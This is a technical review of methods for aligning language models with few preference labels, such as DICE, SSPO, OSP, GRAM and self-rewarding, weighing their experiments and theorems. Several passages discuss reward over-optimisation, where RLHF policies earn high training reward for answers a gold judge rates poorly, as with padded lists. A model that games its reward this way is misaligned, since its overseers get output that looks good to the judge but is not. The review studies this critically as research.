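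DICE's other addition is replay, which draws part of each round's training data from the original labelled pairs to keep an imperfect judge from overwriting what the policy learned from real labels. Replay made only a modest difference. Zephyr did best when half its data came from the original pairs, scoring 20.7% against 18.9% with no replay. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did best when a tenth did, scoring 27.5% against 26.9%, and larger shares lowered its score.

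Both of DICE's starting models had already been trained on all of UltraFeedback, so DICE does not start from few labels. It shows that a model can gain more from labels after DPO has used them. Repeated DPO on stored pairs raised Zephyr from 12.7% to 13.4% at best and Llama from 18.2% to 22.5%, while two rounds of DICE raised them to 20.7% and 27.5%.

Chen and colleagues also ran one of the experiments that could help explain OSP's lead over RLHF, but with a different judge. They used Zephyr's implicit reward as the reward model for PPO. The length-controlled win rate was 13.3%, compared with 19.0% after one round of DICE. They didn't tune PPO, and DICE had the advantage of its length penalty and replay, so the result isn't conclusive. Still, it suggests that a method's success can depend more on how it uses the judge's outputs than on the judge itself.

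*Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (2024) introduces Self-Judge, a method in which the model gives its judgments as text. One model is trained both to follow ordinary instructions and to choose the better of two answers. It then judges new answers from a policy that started as a copy of it. The aim is to avoid a separate reward model during online training, which saves memory but doesn't necessarily reduce the number of labels needed.

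### Self-labelling inside RLHF

Huang and colleagues use self-labelling to improve the reward model rather than replace it. They first train a reward model on 15% of the labelled pairs set aside for that purpose. They then hide the labels on the remaining pairs and have the model score each answer from 0 to 1. At first they keep only pairs in which one answer scores above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. They train the reward model on these pairs, using its own judgments as labels, and repeat the cycle.

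When too few pairs pass this test, the method selects pairs whose scores differ by at least 0.3. A pair with scores of 0.95 and 0.60 now qualifies, although both answers count as good. This is meant to teach finer distinctions. Training stops when too few pairs pass either test (fewer than about 600 for the dialogue data). The finished reward model then guides PPO in the usual way.

For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, judge accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness data rose from 56.9% to 68.6%, close to the 70.5% of a reward model trained on all the labels. On summaries it rose from 58.0% to 68.4%, compared with 68.6% with all the labels. The average gain across three models and four data sets was 7.9 points, but it was only 2.4 points on a very large collection of programming questions, where 15% of the labels was already plenty.

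A model can learn from its own labels in this way if its confident verdicts are right more often than its others. Huang and colleagues offer a proof that accuracy never falls, but it assumes only that confident verdicts are right more than half the time, which isn't enough. A reward model with 65% accuracy could easily get worse by training on labels that are 55% correct, especially if the mistakes follow a pattern. The experiments are better evidence, although they lack a useful control in which the first reward model is trained for as many steps on its original labels.

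The full procedure also used human choices from about 40% of the pairs, not just 15%. Before training the reward model, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model on the preferred answers from 30% of each data set. They then used another 65% for the reward model, keeping the labels on 15% of those pairs. For the helpfulness data, the reward model alone had roughly 11,500 labels, far more than the 2,000 at which reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments began to do better than chance.

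The effect on the policy was smaller and harder to judge. When GPT-4 compared answers to MT-Bench questions, the Llama policy beat its SFT model 116 times, lost 92 times and tied 112 times. Against a policy whose reward model was trained on all the labels, the Llama policy won 96 comparisons and lost 114. Huang and colleagues report no PPO run with the original reward model, which was trained on 15% of the labels. They therefore show that self-labelling improved the reward model, but not that it led to a better policy than ordinary RLHF with the same labels.

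Even so, the method makes the contrast between self-judging and RLHF less clear. In Zhai and colleagues' summary experiment, the reward model trained on 2% of the labels was 57% accurate, about where Llama 3 began here. If self-labelling could raise such a model to 68%, OSP's baseline would be much stronger. Nobody has shown that self-labelling can do so from fewer than 2,000 labels. It can also help when labels are more plentiful. With 60% of the labels, Huang and colleagues' reward model reached 71.8%, slightly better than ordinary training on all of them.

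### Learning from answers that already exist

Unlike SPA, DICE and OSP, SSPO does not have the policy write new answers, which makes it a useful check on how much of the other methods' success comes from the online loop. It combines 611 or 6,113 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback with 20,786 answers from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated with ChatGPT. Each UltraChat prompt has only one answer and no label.

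SSPO therefore compares each answer with a threshold. An answer's score is

score(x, y) = β · log π(y|x) / (number of tokens in y)

so an answer scores highly if the policy finds its tokens probable on average. From the labelled pairs, SSPO estimates how the scores of winners and losers are distributed and places the threshold where it would misclassify the fewest. Training then makes unlabelled answers above the threshold more likely and those below it less likely. At first only the labelled pairs count. Their weight then falls towards their share of the data, which is about 3% with 611 pairs.

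Lee and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a threshold separates all the winners from all the losers if their scores are far enough apart. For 95% certainty with 611 pairs and bell-shaped scores, this condition requires the averages of winners and losers to be about nine standard deviations apart. A policy that separated them so well would hardly need more training, so the theorem offers little support where labels are scarce and scores overlap.

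On Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, SSPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.7% with 611 pairs and 30.0% with 6,113. None of the six rival methods exceeded 19.1%, even with 6,113 pairs. SSPO's advantage was much less clear on Llama 3. With 611 pairs, it scored about 15%, roughly level with the best rival given the same number and below the 16.7% that one rival reached with 6,113. With 6,113 pairs, SSPO led with 20.7%.

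Every Llama result in Lee and colleagues' SSPO comparison is below the 21.4% that Kim and colleagues measured for Llama-3-8B-Instruct before any additional training. Lee and colleagues name that model as their starting model, but they also describe their starting models as already fine-tuned on UltraChat, so they may have used a different version. Their main comparison doesn't include the starting models' scores, so it doesn't show whether training helped.

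SSPO uses no fresh answers, so they can't explain its success on Mistral. That success may come partly from correctly labelled UltraChat answers, as Lee and colleagues argue, and partly from further exposure to a stronger model's writing. In their example, a user asks how to sew a button on a shirt. A model trained by a rival method answers in two sentences, while SSPO's model gives a list of materials and numbered steps, much like an UltraChat answer on the same subject. SSPO's model may have recovered a preference for such answers from the unlabelled text, or it may be imitating that text.

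One test of SSPO suggests that accurate labels were not essential. SSPO requires an assumed share of good answers among the unlabelled ones, which affects both the threshold and the weight of each label. With 6,113 pairs, an assumed share of 50% gave the 30.0% win rate, while 10% gave 25.6% and 90% gave 25.7%. The 10% and 90% settings should produce quite different labels, yet both runs beat every rival by more than six points. Training on the same UltraChat answers with randomly assigned labels would show how much of the gain remains when the labels carry no information.

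A small experiment with artificial data gives another reason for caution. Each answer was a single word, and the shorter of two words was always better. SSPO chose correctly 76% of the time after training on ten pairs with half of the labels reversed, but accuracy fell to 56% as the number of these pairs rose to 100. Labels that are wrong half the time can't show which word is better, so the 76% must have come from something else, such as the model's initial bias or the choice of settings.

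### Whose labels were scarce?

UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, as Huang and colleagues note, although Kim and colleagues describe their 2,000 seed pairs as human-labelled and call the dataset's labels the ground truth. UltraFeedback consists of about 64,000 prompts and 256,000 answers that language models wrote and GPT-4 scored. The SPA, DICE and SSPO experiments therefore simulate the scarcity of human labels. The experimenters had a large set of GPT-4 judgements and, for SPA and SSPO, withheld most of it.

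The simulation probably makes the task easier. GPT-4 is a single judge applying one set of instructions, whereas human annotators differ in taste and attention, so 2,000 human labels may be less consistent and harder to learn from. GPT-4 models also grade AlpacaEval 2.0, so a method that extends GPT-4's preferences from a small sample will do well there even where people would disagree with GPT-4, for example about how much detail an answer needs.

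The experiments on self-evolved reward learning offer some evidence about the difference, because the helpfulness data do have human labels. Huang and colleagues replaced the human labels in the 15% seed set with labels from GPT-4o and repeated the self-labelling. The final reward model agreed with human choices on 67.6% of test pairs, compared with 68.6% with human seed labels. GPT-4o was a close substitute for human annotators on everyday requests to an assistant, at an estimated $0.0135 per label instead of $0.67.

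## Does the advantage carry over to domains without labels?

Many fields don't have even a few hundred labels. Zhai and colleagues used a judge trained on one kind of request to guide training on another. OSP still performed well, while RLHF with all the labels over-optimised badly. Other experiments suggest that judges that answer in words, as OSP's does, may generally carry over to new kinds of request, but the results are less favourable for the implicit reward that SPA and DICE use.

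### What changes with the domain

Suppose all the labels come from general conversations with an assistant, and a team wants a model that answers questions about baking. A user asks why her sponge cake sank. The policy may never have trained on a question like this, and the judge may never have seen a labelled answer to one, so it has to choose between "your oven was too cool" and "you opened the door too early" using what it learned elsewhere. The policy's answers also change during training, even if the prompts don't. If the judge overrates lists of tips, the policy may soon write lists of fifteen tips, although annotators never compared lists that long.

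*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes prompt shift, where a judge is given new kinds of prompt, from response shift, where it is given new kinds of answer to familiar prompts. Training causes response shift because the policy's answers become less like the SFT model's. For this reason, *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) also tests reward models on answers from a second language model. On mathematics problems, reward models that score each step of a solution generally handled the second model's answers better than those that score only the result.

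Zhai and colleagues trained their policies on questions from the new domains before testing them there, so their experiment tests the judge and the reward model under combined prompt and response shift. It does not test whether a policy trained on general dialogue would answer baking questions better without further training.

### Training on baking and academia

One version of the judge and the reward model was trained on all of Anthropic's helpfulness data, and another on 2% of it. TinyLlama policies were then trained on unlabelled questions from the askbaking and askacademia parts of Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a collection of Reddit questions and answers. SteamSHP, which scored the answers, had been trained on labelled pairs from both the helpfulness data and SHP, so it had used labels from the new domains that the judge and the reward model had not.

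The results are training curves averaged over four seeds, with no table of values, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of the differences. RLHF with the full-data reward model earned high training rewards for answers that SteamSHP rated poorly. OSP showed no such over-optimisation in either domain. Surprisingly, both methods generalised better with 2% of the dialogue labels than with all of them.

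Zhai and colleagues suggest that the RLHF reward model trained on 2% of the labels, which was barely better than chance on dialogue, was too weak to optimise the policy effectively. If they are right, RLHF with 2% of the labels did better mainly because it harmed the policy less.

That explanation does not work for OSP, whose full-data version was not over-optimised. Perhaps a judge trained on many dialogue labels becomes too specialised in dialogue. But the two versions may also have differed in their SFT models and settings, as they did in the main dialogue experiments, where the 2% version used a β twenty times as large. Zhai and colleagues don't report either judge's accuracy on SHP's own labelled pairs, which would have shown directly whether fewer dialogue labels made a better judge of baking answers.

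### Preferences or something else?

Zhai and colleagues take the result as confirmation that modelling preferences, instead of replacing them with rewards, can avoid reward hacking. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives this some theoretical support by proving that when preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, the best reward model depends on which answers it was fitted to.

Suppose people prefer C to D, D to E and E to C, each with a strength of 0.7, and the SFT model nearly always writes D. Most labelled pairs then include D, and the best reward model for them ranks C above D and D above E. If training leads the policy to write mostly C, the best reward model for its new answers ranks E above C and C above D, but a reward model fitted to the old answers still ranks E last. A judge that compares two answers directly can represent all three preferences, whichever answers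 the policy writes.

This is a real limitation of rewards, but the experiment doesn't show that preferences about baking or academic life are circular. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generative Reward Models* that when the Bradley-Terry model fits, RLHF already optimises a preference if it measures each reward against that of a fixed reference answer. The judge's preference can be just as wrong as a reward model's score when the answers are unfamiliar.

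Freezing the judge can't explain the difference either, since RLHF's reward model was frozen too. A more plausible cause is that OSP limits how much any one verdict can affect an update, whereas in PPO a few greatly overrated answers can dominate an update. The limit only slows the damage, because a judge that always favours longer lists still pushes the policy towards them.

OSP may also have stayed closer to the SFT model, which would have given it fewer chances to find overrated answers. The settings don't show whether it did, because RLHF's KL coefficient was larger than OSP's β but was weighed against an unbounded reward, whereas OSP's β was weighed against a probability. Zhai and colleagues don't report how far the policies moved, so a difference in distance could account for much of the result.

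All the evidence in the new domains comes from SteamSHP. Neither GPT-4 nor people judged these answers. If SteamSHP shares the OSP judge's tendency to favour longer answers, it would miss a decline in quality caused by padding.

### Judges that answer in words

The larger claim behind OSP's result is that a judge that gives its verdict as text transfers better than a reward model with a new scoring layer. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training both kinds on the same 400,000 preference pairs. Its text judge predicts the letter of the better answer, much as OSP's does. The table gives judge accuracy in percent.

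| Judge | Held-out pairs from the training source | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring layer, 8B | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Scoring layer with regularisation, 8B | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
| Text judge, 8B | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| GRAM, 8B | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 |
| Scoring layer, 3B | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Scoring layer with regularisation, 3B | 65.6 | 71.2 | 72.4 |
| Text judge, 3B | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |
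| GRAM, 3B | 70.6 | 83.6 | 81.9 |

At both sizes, the plain text judge scored two or three points below the plain scoring layer on familiar data and about six points above it on RewardBench. RewardBench has roughly 3,000 pairs, so the six-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference on familiar data is less certain because that test had only 1,000 pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that a scoring layer overfits more easily because it maps an answer directly to a number. The text judge's task is noisier and harder, which may force it to learn something more general.

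The table shows the regularisation that Yang, Ding and colleagues proposed. It brought the scoring layer almost level with the text judge on HHH-Alignment at 8 billion parameters, but lowered accuracy on all three tests at 3 billion. A better-trained scoring layer can therefore narrow the gap, but not reliably.

GRAM is a text judge with an additional stage of training. Before it sees any preference labels, it learns to write two different answers to each prompt. It then learns to predict preferences with softened labels, aiming for a probability of 0.9 rather than 1 for the preferred answer. Wang and colleagues varied the unlabelled data while keeping 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries for the final stage. Accuracy on summaries was

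- 56.5% for an ordinary reward model without the additional stage
- 67.4% with 100,000 unlabelled examples that excluded summaries
- 71.6% with general unlabelled examples that included some summaries
- 74.7% with unlabelled pairs of summaries alone

So unlabelled answers from a new field can make a judge considerably better in that field. But every version had 5,000 labels from the field. The first was an ordinary reward model trained only on those labels, so some of the gain over it may have come from something other than the unlabelled data.

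These accuracy figures don't establish that a text judge resists over-optimisation. Wang and colleagues also used their judges to pick the best of up to 244 answers and measured the gold reward of the chosen answers. With the baseline judges, which included text judges, the gold reward fell once the KL divergence passed 3, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 54 answers. GRAM lessened the problem. This weighs against Zhai and colleagues' explanation, because judging preferences in words did not by itself prevent the decline.

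### When the judge reasons first

The judges in OSP and GRAM give a verdict immediately. Mahan and colleagues compared that approach with judges that write out their reasoning first. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they trained one set of judges on UltraFeedback, which covers general requests. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the scoring layer, the immediate text judge and the best reasoning judge all reached 73% to 74%. On RewardBench, the immediate text judge reached 78.9% and the reasoning judge 81.9%, both ahead of the scoring layer.

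The contrast was much sharper after training on UltraInteract, a set of mathematics, coding and logic problems. The scoring layer was about 94% accurate on held-out UltraInteract pairs but worse than chance on RewardBench's reasoning questions. The immediate text judge scored 70.8% on those questions, still below the 76.6% of the original model when it reasoned before judging. The trained reasoning judge scored 87.2% on the same questions and 90.2% on UltraInteract. On RewardBench's other questions, however, it scored 75.0%, slightly below the original model's 78.0%. Labels from one domain can therefore make a judge worse in another, which makes it more plausible that OSP's 2% judge was the better judge of baking answers.

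The reasoning judge's performance depended heavily on how it was trained. Mahan and colleagues had the model write reasoning and a verdict for each labelled pair, then used DPO to favour reasoning that led to the right verdict over reasoning that led to the wrong one. Training the model only to imitate the successful reasoning barely improved it. They also tried training on reasoning written by a model that was given the right verdict. The resulting judge did well on data like its training data but worse than the original model on RewardBench. They suspect that it had learned explanations unlike those it would write itself, and therefore did poorly when it had to reason about something new.

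Making this work takes more than a large model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes an unsuccessful attempt to use reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as a judge that writes critiques. Its developers then switched to a smaller model that had already learned to reason before responding, and concluded that their approach required such a model. OSP's TinyLlama judge is small and has not had that training, so the results for reasoning judges are more informative about what self-judging could become than about the OSP experiment.

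None of these comparisons uses as few labels as OSP's 2% runs. Wang and colleagues saw the same trade-off between familiar and unfamiliar data with 40,000 pairs as with 400,000, but 40,000 is more than twenty times the number available to OSP's judge.

### The implicit reward does less well

Lin and colleagues compared the implicit reward, which SPA and DICE use as their judge, with an ordinary reward model. They trained both on each of three preference data sets, using Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, then tested each judge on held-out pairs from its own data set and on five other data sets.

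Averaged over the nine combinations of model and training set, the implicit reward and the separate reward model were almost equally accurate on familiar data, at 76.7% and 76.6%. On the other data sets, the figures were 63.5% and 66.3%. The separate reward model was more accurate in more than 90% of the comparisons on unfamiliar data, but in only 52% of those on familiar data. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward was less accurate by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

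One result from the same experiments suggests that both kinds of judge may be much less accurate in new domains. When Gemma-2B learned from Anthropic's dialogue data, the implicit reward and the separate reward model both scored over 70% on dialogue, but only 56.5% and 55.2% on summaries. The switch from dialogue to summaries affected accuracy much more than the choice of judge did.

The weakness of the implicit reward also affected the policy. Lin and colleagues trained a Gemma-2B policy for two rounds on its own answers to new prompts, using either a separate reward model or the implicit reward to choose the winners. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the separate reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit reward. Kim and colleagues found the opposite in SPA, where the implicit reward trained a better policy than PairRM did. One difference is that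 SPA updates its judge every round, whereas Lin and colleagues fixed theirs before the first round. They also trained their reward model specifically for the comparison, while PairRM was an existing one.

### Why wording matters

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence against one proposed explanation, that the implicit reward has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. In the paper's test puzzle, a correct answer is a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start, which is much easier to check than to find. The implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than a scoring layer's 98.0%, even though the underlying model could not write a single correct route.

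Their own explanation concerns wording. Let h(x, y) be the list of numbers with which the language model represents a prompt and answer just before its final layer. If training changes only the scoring layer, learning that A is better than B changes the score of some other answer y′ to a prompt x′ in proportion to

h(x′, y′) · [ h(x, A) − h(x, B) ]

The product is positive when the new answer's representation is more like A's than B's. Since these representations largely reflect meaning, an answer that means the same as A tends to gain even if the two share no words.

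The implicit reward also depends on the exact wording. Suppose A begins with "Yes" and B with "No". Raising the probability of "Yes" lowers the probability of every other opening word, including "Certainly", so an answer that agrees with A in different words can lose reward.

This happened in an experiment with statements that a model could agree or disagree with. Razin and colleagues wrote four agreeing answers and four disagreeing ones, and trained both kinds of judge to prefer agreement. Both judges ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the scoring layer was still perfect, but the implicit reward was about 2% accurate. Random guessing would have been about 50% accurate, so the implicit reward had learned to rank nearly all the paraphrases the wrong way round.

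Results were less extreme with real preference data. In six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the implicit reward was usually worse than a separate reward model on paraphrased or translated answers, but as good or better when the subject changed from general requests to mathematics and code. This conflicts with some of Lin and colleagues' results. Their Gemma-2B model trained on UltraFeedback scored 71.7% on RewardBench's reasoning questions with the implicit reward and 83.0% with a separate reward model. But when the training data came from Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' conversations with pairs of models, the implicit reward scored higher, at 73.6% against 62.0%. The effect of changing the subject evidently depends on the training data and the model, whereas the sensitivity to wording has a clear cause.

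Wording is a particular problem for self-judging because the policy's phrasing changes throughout training. Razin and colleagues report that their main conclusions about scoring layers also hold for judges that give their verdicts in words, although the judges they tested assess whether a single answer is good instead of comparing two. If those conclusions extend to comparisons, OSP's judge should handle rephrased answers better than the judges in SPA and DICE.

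### Do the policies themselves generalise?

A team might not train on baking questions and instead hope that a policy trained on general dialogue will answer them well. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, describes RLHF models as generalising impressively to new prompts, but notes that their answers vary less and that their probabilities may no longer match how often they are right. Both side effects would matter for self-judging, because a policy learns little from comparing seven nearly identical answers, and a preference strength is only useful if the judge's probabilities are reliable. The second problem is a reason to take those probabilities from the SFT model, as OSP does, rather than from the policy in training.

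Theory is of limited use for unfamiliar domains. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the policy's generalisation error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. Cutting the data to 2% would make the bound about seven times as large. But the proof assumes a linear reward and training data that cover the relevant features of the answers, and that coverage is likely to be missing in a domain without labels.

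Recent work disputes the view that reinforcement learning generalises while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) memorises. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), SFT matched or exceeded reinforcement learning on decision-making tasks once the training data included varied prompts and worked reasoning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that SFT can generalise better than reinforcement learning when the data are carefully mixed and both methods have the same budget for generating answers. Both papers study reinforcement learning in general rather than RLHF in particular, but their results suggest that a comparison of OSP and RLHF on untrained domains should give both policies equally varied prompts and include an SFT model trained on varied data. Zhai and colleagues did not run that comparison.

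## Can a model improve with no preference labels at all?

The policies trained on baking and academic questions had no labels from those fields, but their judge had learned from labelled dialogue. Without any preference labels, a model learns only from its own judgments of its own answers. The data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, implies that this cannot add information the model didn't already have. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that the gain must be computational. A model may contain knowledge that it cannot easily use when it writes, and training can make that knowledge easier to use.

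### Judging better than writing

Suppose a model writes 100 summaries of the flatmate post, and 40 of them state the writer's question. The same model then reads all 100 and keeps 80% of those that state the question and 40% of those that don't. That leaves 32 summaries with the question and 24 without it, so the share that state it rises from 40% to 57%. Fine-tuning on the remaining summaries should teach the model to state the question about 57% of the time.

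Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this increase of 17 points the generation-verification gap:

gap = J(answers reweighted by the model's own verdicts) − J(original answers)

J is the average true quality of the answers. The relative gap divides the increase on each prompt by the room for improvement. Here the increase is 17 points out of a possible 60, which gives a relative gap of 0.29. The gap would be zero if the model kept both kinds of summary equally often, and negative if it favoured summaries without the question.

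To improve, a model needs more than a positive gap. Its answers must vary, so that it has something to choose between, and the trained model must reproduce the quality of the kept answers. If the trained model falls short of that quality by at most ε, it improves by at least the gap minus ε.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in pretrained Qwen, Llama and Yi models, sampling 128 answers to each prompt and one verdict on each answer. They report that on mathematics problems, the smallest models and Llama-2 7B had no positive gap with nearly every judging method, although another of their tables lists a gap of 3.4 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2 with one method at its best threshold. In larger models, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute, as long as the model wrote out its reasoning before giving a score. The results for small models fit those for TinyLlama,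 which judged at about chance until Zhai and colleagues trained it on labels.

The method of judging also mattered. Reading a verdict from the probability of the word "Correct" gave no positive gap in some models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, whereas judging through written reasoning always gave one in medium and large models. OSP also reads its verdicts from token probabilities, but it compares two answers instead of judging one at a time. Different methods made partly different mistakes, so combining them helped. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2, three methods gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points when used separately and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three.

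Models gained almost nothing on some tasks. On 3,610 trivia questions, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 answered 41% correctly, but its gap was below one point. A model that hasn't learned a fact is unlikely to identify it among its own guesses. On small sudoku puzzles, which are easier to check than to solve, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 9% to 26%. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing on these puzzles because they couldn't check solutions reliably.

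By analogy, a model should find it easier to improve its summaries than its baking advice. It can reread the post to check whether a summary leaves out the move, but deciding whether a cool oven or an opened door made a cake sink requires knowledge of baking that it may not have. However, all of Song and colleagues' tasks have answers that a program can check. For summaries, J depends on what people prefer, so measuring the gap requires the missing preference labels.

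Their experiments also show that a model can seem to improve because it learns the answer format that the scoring program expects. After one round of training, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 models had learned this format and were more accurate than the filtered answers they had trained on. The gap itself shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds.

### Making likely answers likelier

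Huang and colleagues describe self-improvement as sharpening, meaning any process that shifts a model towards the answers to which it gives the highest self-reward. The self-reward can come from a judging prompt like OSP's. Their theorems use a simpler one, the log-probability that the original model gives to the whole answer:

r(x, y) = log π₀(y|x)

Putting this reward into the RLHF objective gives an exact solution that raises every probability to a power and rescales the results to add up to one:

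π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^(1 + 1/β)

Suppose a question has only three possible answers, C, D and E. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the original model.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| β = 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.000 |

Training with β at 0.5 raises accuracy on this question from 50% to 78% if C is correct, but lowers it from 30% to 17% if D is correct. Sharpening therefore helps only if a model's more likely answers tend to be the good ones. Huang and colleagues found that correct answers tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones in every combination of model and task they examined.

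A model may not give its most likely answer, because it writes one token at a time. Suppose a summary can begin with "I" (probability 0.6) or "Moving" (0.4). After "I", the most likely continuation has a probability of 0.3, so the whole summary has a probability of 0.18. After "Moving", one continuation has a probability of 0.9, for a total of 0.36. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, produces the 0.18 summary and misses the 0.36 one. Finding the most likely answer can be extremely hard, but calculating the probability of a given answer is easy. Training can therefore do the search in advance by sampling many answers and making the most likely of them more probable. Once the most likely answer has a probability above one half, greedy decoding is certain to find it.

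Sampling can only find answers that the model sometimes writes. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of

1 / π₀(likeliest answer | x)

An answer with a probability of 1% turns up about once in 100 samples. In the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples proportional to this coefficient.

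Long answers make the coefficient very large. A 30-token summary whose tokens each have a probability of 0.7 has a total probability of about 1 in 44,000. Huang and colleagues offer a weaker definition, which also counts answers almost as probable as the most likely one and requires much less coverage. They also show that a method that deliberately explores can avoid the dependence on coverage in some idealised models. Still, their main results suit short or tightly constrained answers better than open-ended writing.

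The experiments drew 50 answers per question and kept the most likely one. This always beat taking a single random sample. It also beat greedy decoding for at least one model on every task, but not for every combination of model and task. The method failed when the model was poor at the task or when choosing by probability favoured short answers. Short answers tend to be more probable because each additional token lowers an answer's probability, but on mathematics problems they leave out the working that helps a model reach the right result. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens generally gave larger gains.

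Fine-tuning the model on the selected answers preserved some of the benefit. For Phi-3.5-Mini, accuracy relative to greedy decoding rose by 19% on competition mathematics, 12% on logic questions and only 2% on grade-school mathematics. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they probably overstate what someone could achieve without correct answers to identify that checkpoint.

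In Kim and colleagues' SPA experiments, the simplest judge picked the answer to which the policy assigned a higher probability. This also sharpened the policy, although the policy had already learned from seed preference pairs.

### A guarantee of confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend this theory to repeated rounds. In each round, the current model writes two answers to each of n prompts and scores them by log-probability. The next model learns to match the difference between the scores:

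loss = ( βh − [ log πₜ(C|x) − log πₜ(D|x) ] )²

Here πₜ is the model at the start of round t, which also serves as the reference model, and h is the difference between the two log-ratios, as in OSP. After the first round, prompts are the only external input.

The central quantity is the policy condition number, κₜ, which is Huang and colleagues' coverage coefficient calculated for the model at round t. It is 2 for a model that gives its top answer a probability of 0.5 on every prompt, and much larger for a model that spreads its probability over many answers.

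Fu and colleagues first argue that a single round can't rescue a model that starts out too uncertain. In the worst case, the share of prompts on which the new model gives its top answer a probability of at most one half is no smaller than about

√( κ₀ · log|Π| / n )

where log|Π| measures how many different models the training could produce. If κ₀ times log|Π| is about as large as n, failure remains common whatever the algorithm. As stated, the bound has a loophole, because an algorithm that made the model write the same sentence every time would never fail this test. Huang and colleagues' version closes it by asking how probable the new model makes the *original* model's top answer.

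The main theorem covers T rounds. With high probability, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its top answer a probability of at most 1 − δ is no larger than about

[ 1 / (γδ√n) ] · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

The quantities c and γ describe the models' confidence, where c is the smallest probability that any model gives its top answer over all prompts and rounds, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top answer and the runner-up. Because of the factor 1/√n, quadrupling the number of samples halves the bound. The starting model's condition number appears only in the last term, which shrinks exponentially as T grows. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor start.

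That conclusion is too strong, because c covers every round, including the start. If the starting model gives its top answer a probability of only 1% on some prompt, c can't exceed 0.01. κ₀ also can't exceed 1/c, so the fading term is never larger than the constant term. More rounds can therefore at most halve the bound, and a poor starting model still weakens it by keeping c small.

With c = 0.01, κ₀ = 100 and n = 10,000, the second bracket is 20 after one round, 13 after two and 10.9 after three, and it never falls below 10. If γ is 0.1 and δ is 0.5, the first bracket is 0.2, which gives bounds of 4, 2.6 and 2.2. These bounds are uninformative because a share of prompts can't exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about four million samples per round. The theorem omits constants and logarithmic factors, so these numbers only illustrate its scale, but they suggest that the theorem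 doesn't explain experiments with a few thousand prompts.

The theorem also assumes that training can reach the ideal updated model and that c and γ are both above zero. For ordinary text, γ is very small, since a summary with "can't" and the same summary with "cannot" may be almost equally likely. Fu and colleagues work out a version for a simplified class of models whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, but leave full language models to future work.

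A more basic limit is that the theorem concerns only the final model's confidence in its own top answer, not whether people would prefer that answer or whether it is correct. In the example with three answers, raising the probability of C from 0.50 to 0.996 counts as success whether C is right or wrong. Fu and colleagues say that the early rounds do not aim at an external preference, yet they describe the process as self-correction that protects against a flawed model amplifying its biases. The proof doesn't distinguish a bias from a sound judgement if the model is equally confident in both.

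### OSP without preference labels

Zhai and colleagues base their claim of improvement "without external supervision" on a summarisation experiment with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, in which they did not first train the judge on preference pairs. In the run with the headline result, the policy wrote 21 summaries for each of 200 posts. Ranked pairing turned these 4,200 summaries into 2,000 pairs, and training used the judge's preference strengths as before. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 95% of the time.

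A win rate that high is unlikely to be due to chance. The margin of error is about four to six points if the test used 50 posts with the summaries in both orders, as Zhai and colleagues' other GPT-4 comparisons did. They also compared OSP with an online version of Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding method, which used the same judging prompt but trained with DPO on the best and worst summary for each post. OSP improved faster per prompt, especially with more samples, so the way it used the verdicts seems to have contributed to its gains.

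However, OSP started from a Mistral model already fine-tuned on preferred summaries, not from the released model. Zhai and colleagues describe the 95% as a win rate against "the original model" in their introduction, but against the fine-tuned model in their results. The difference matters because the released model was already a capable assistant, and training it to imitate short forum summaries may have lowered its ratings from GPT-4. Part of the 95% could then come from OSP reversing that drop. A comparison with the released model would settle this, but they don't report one.

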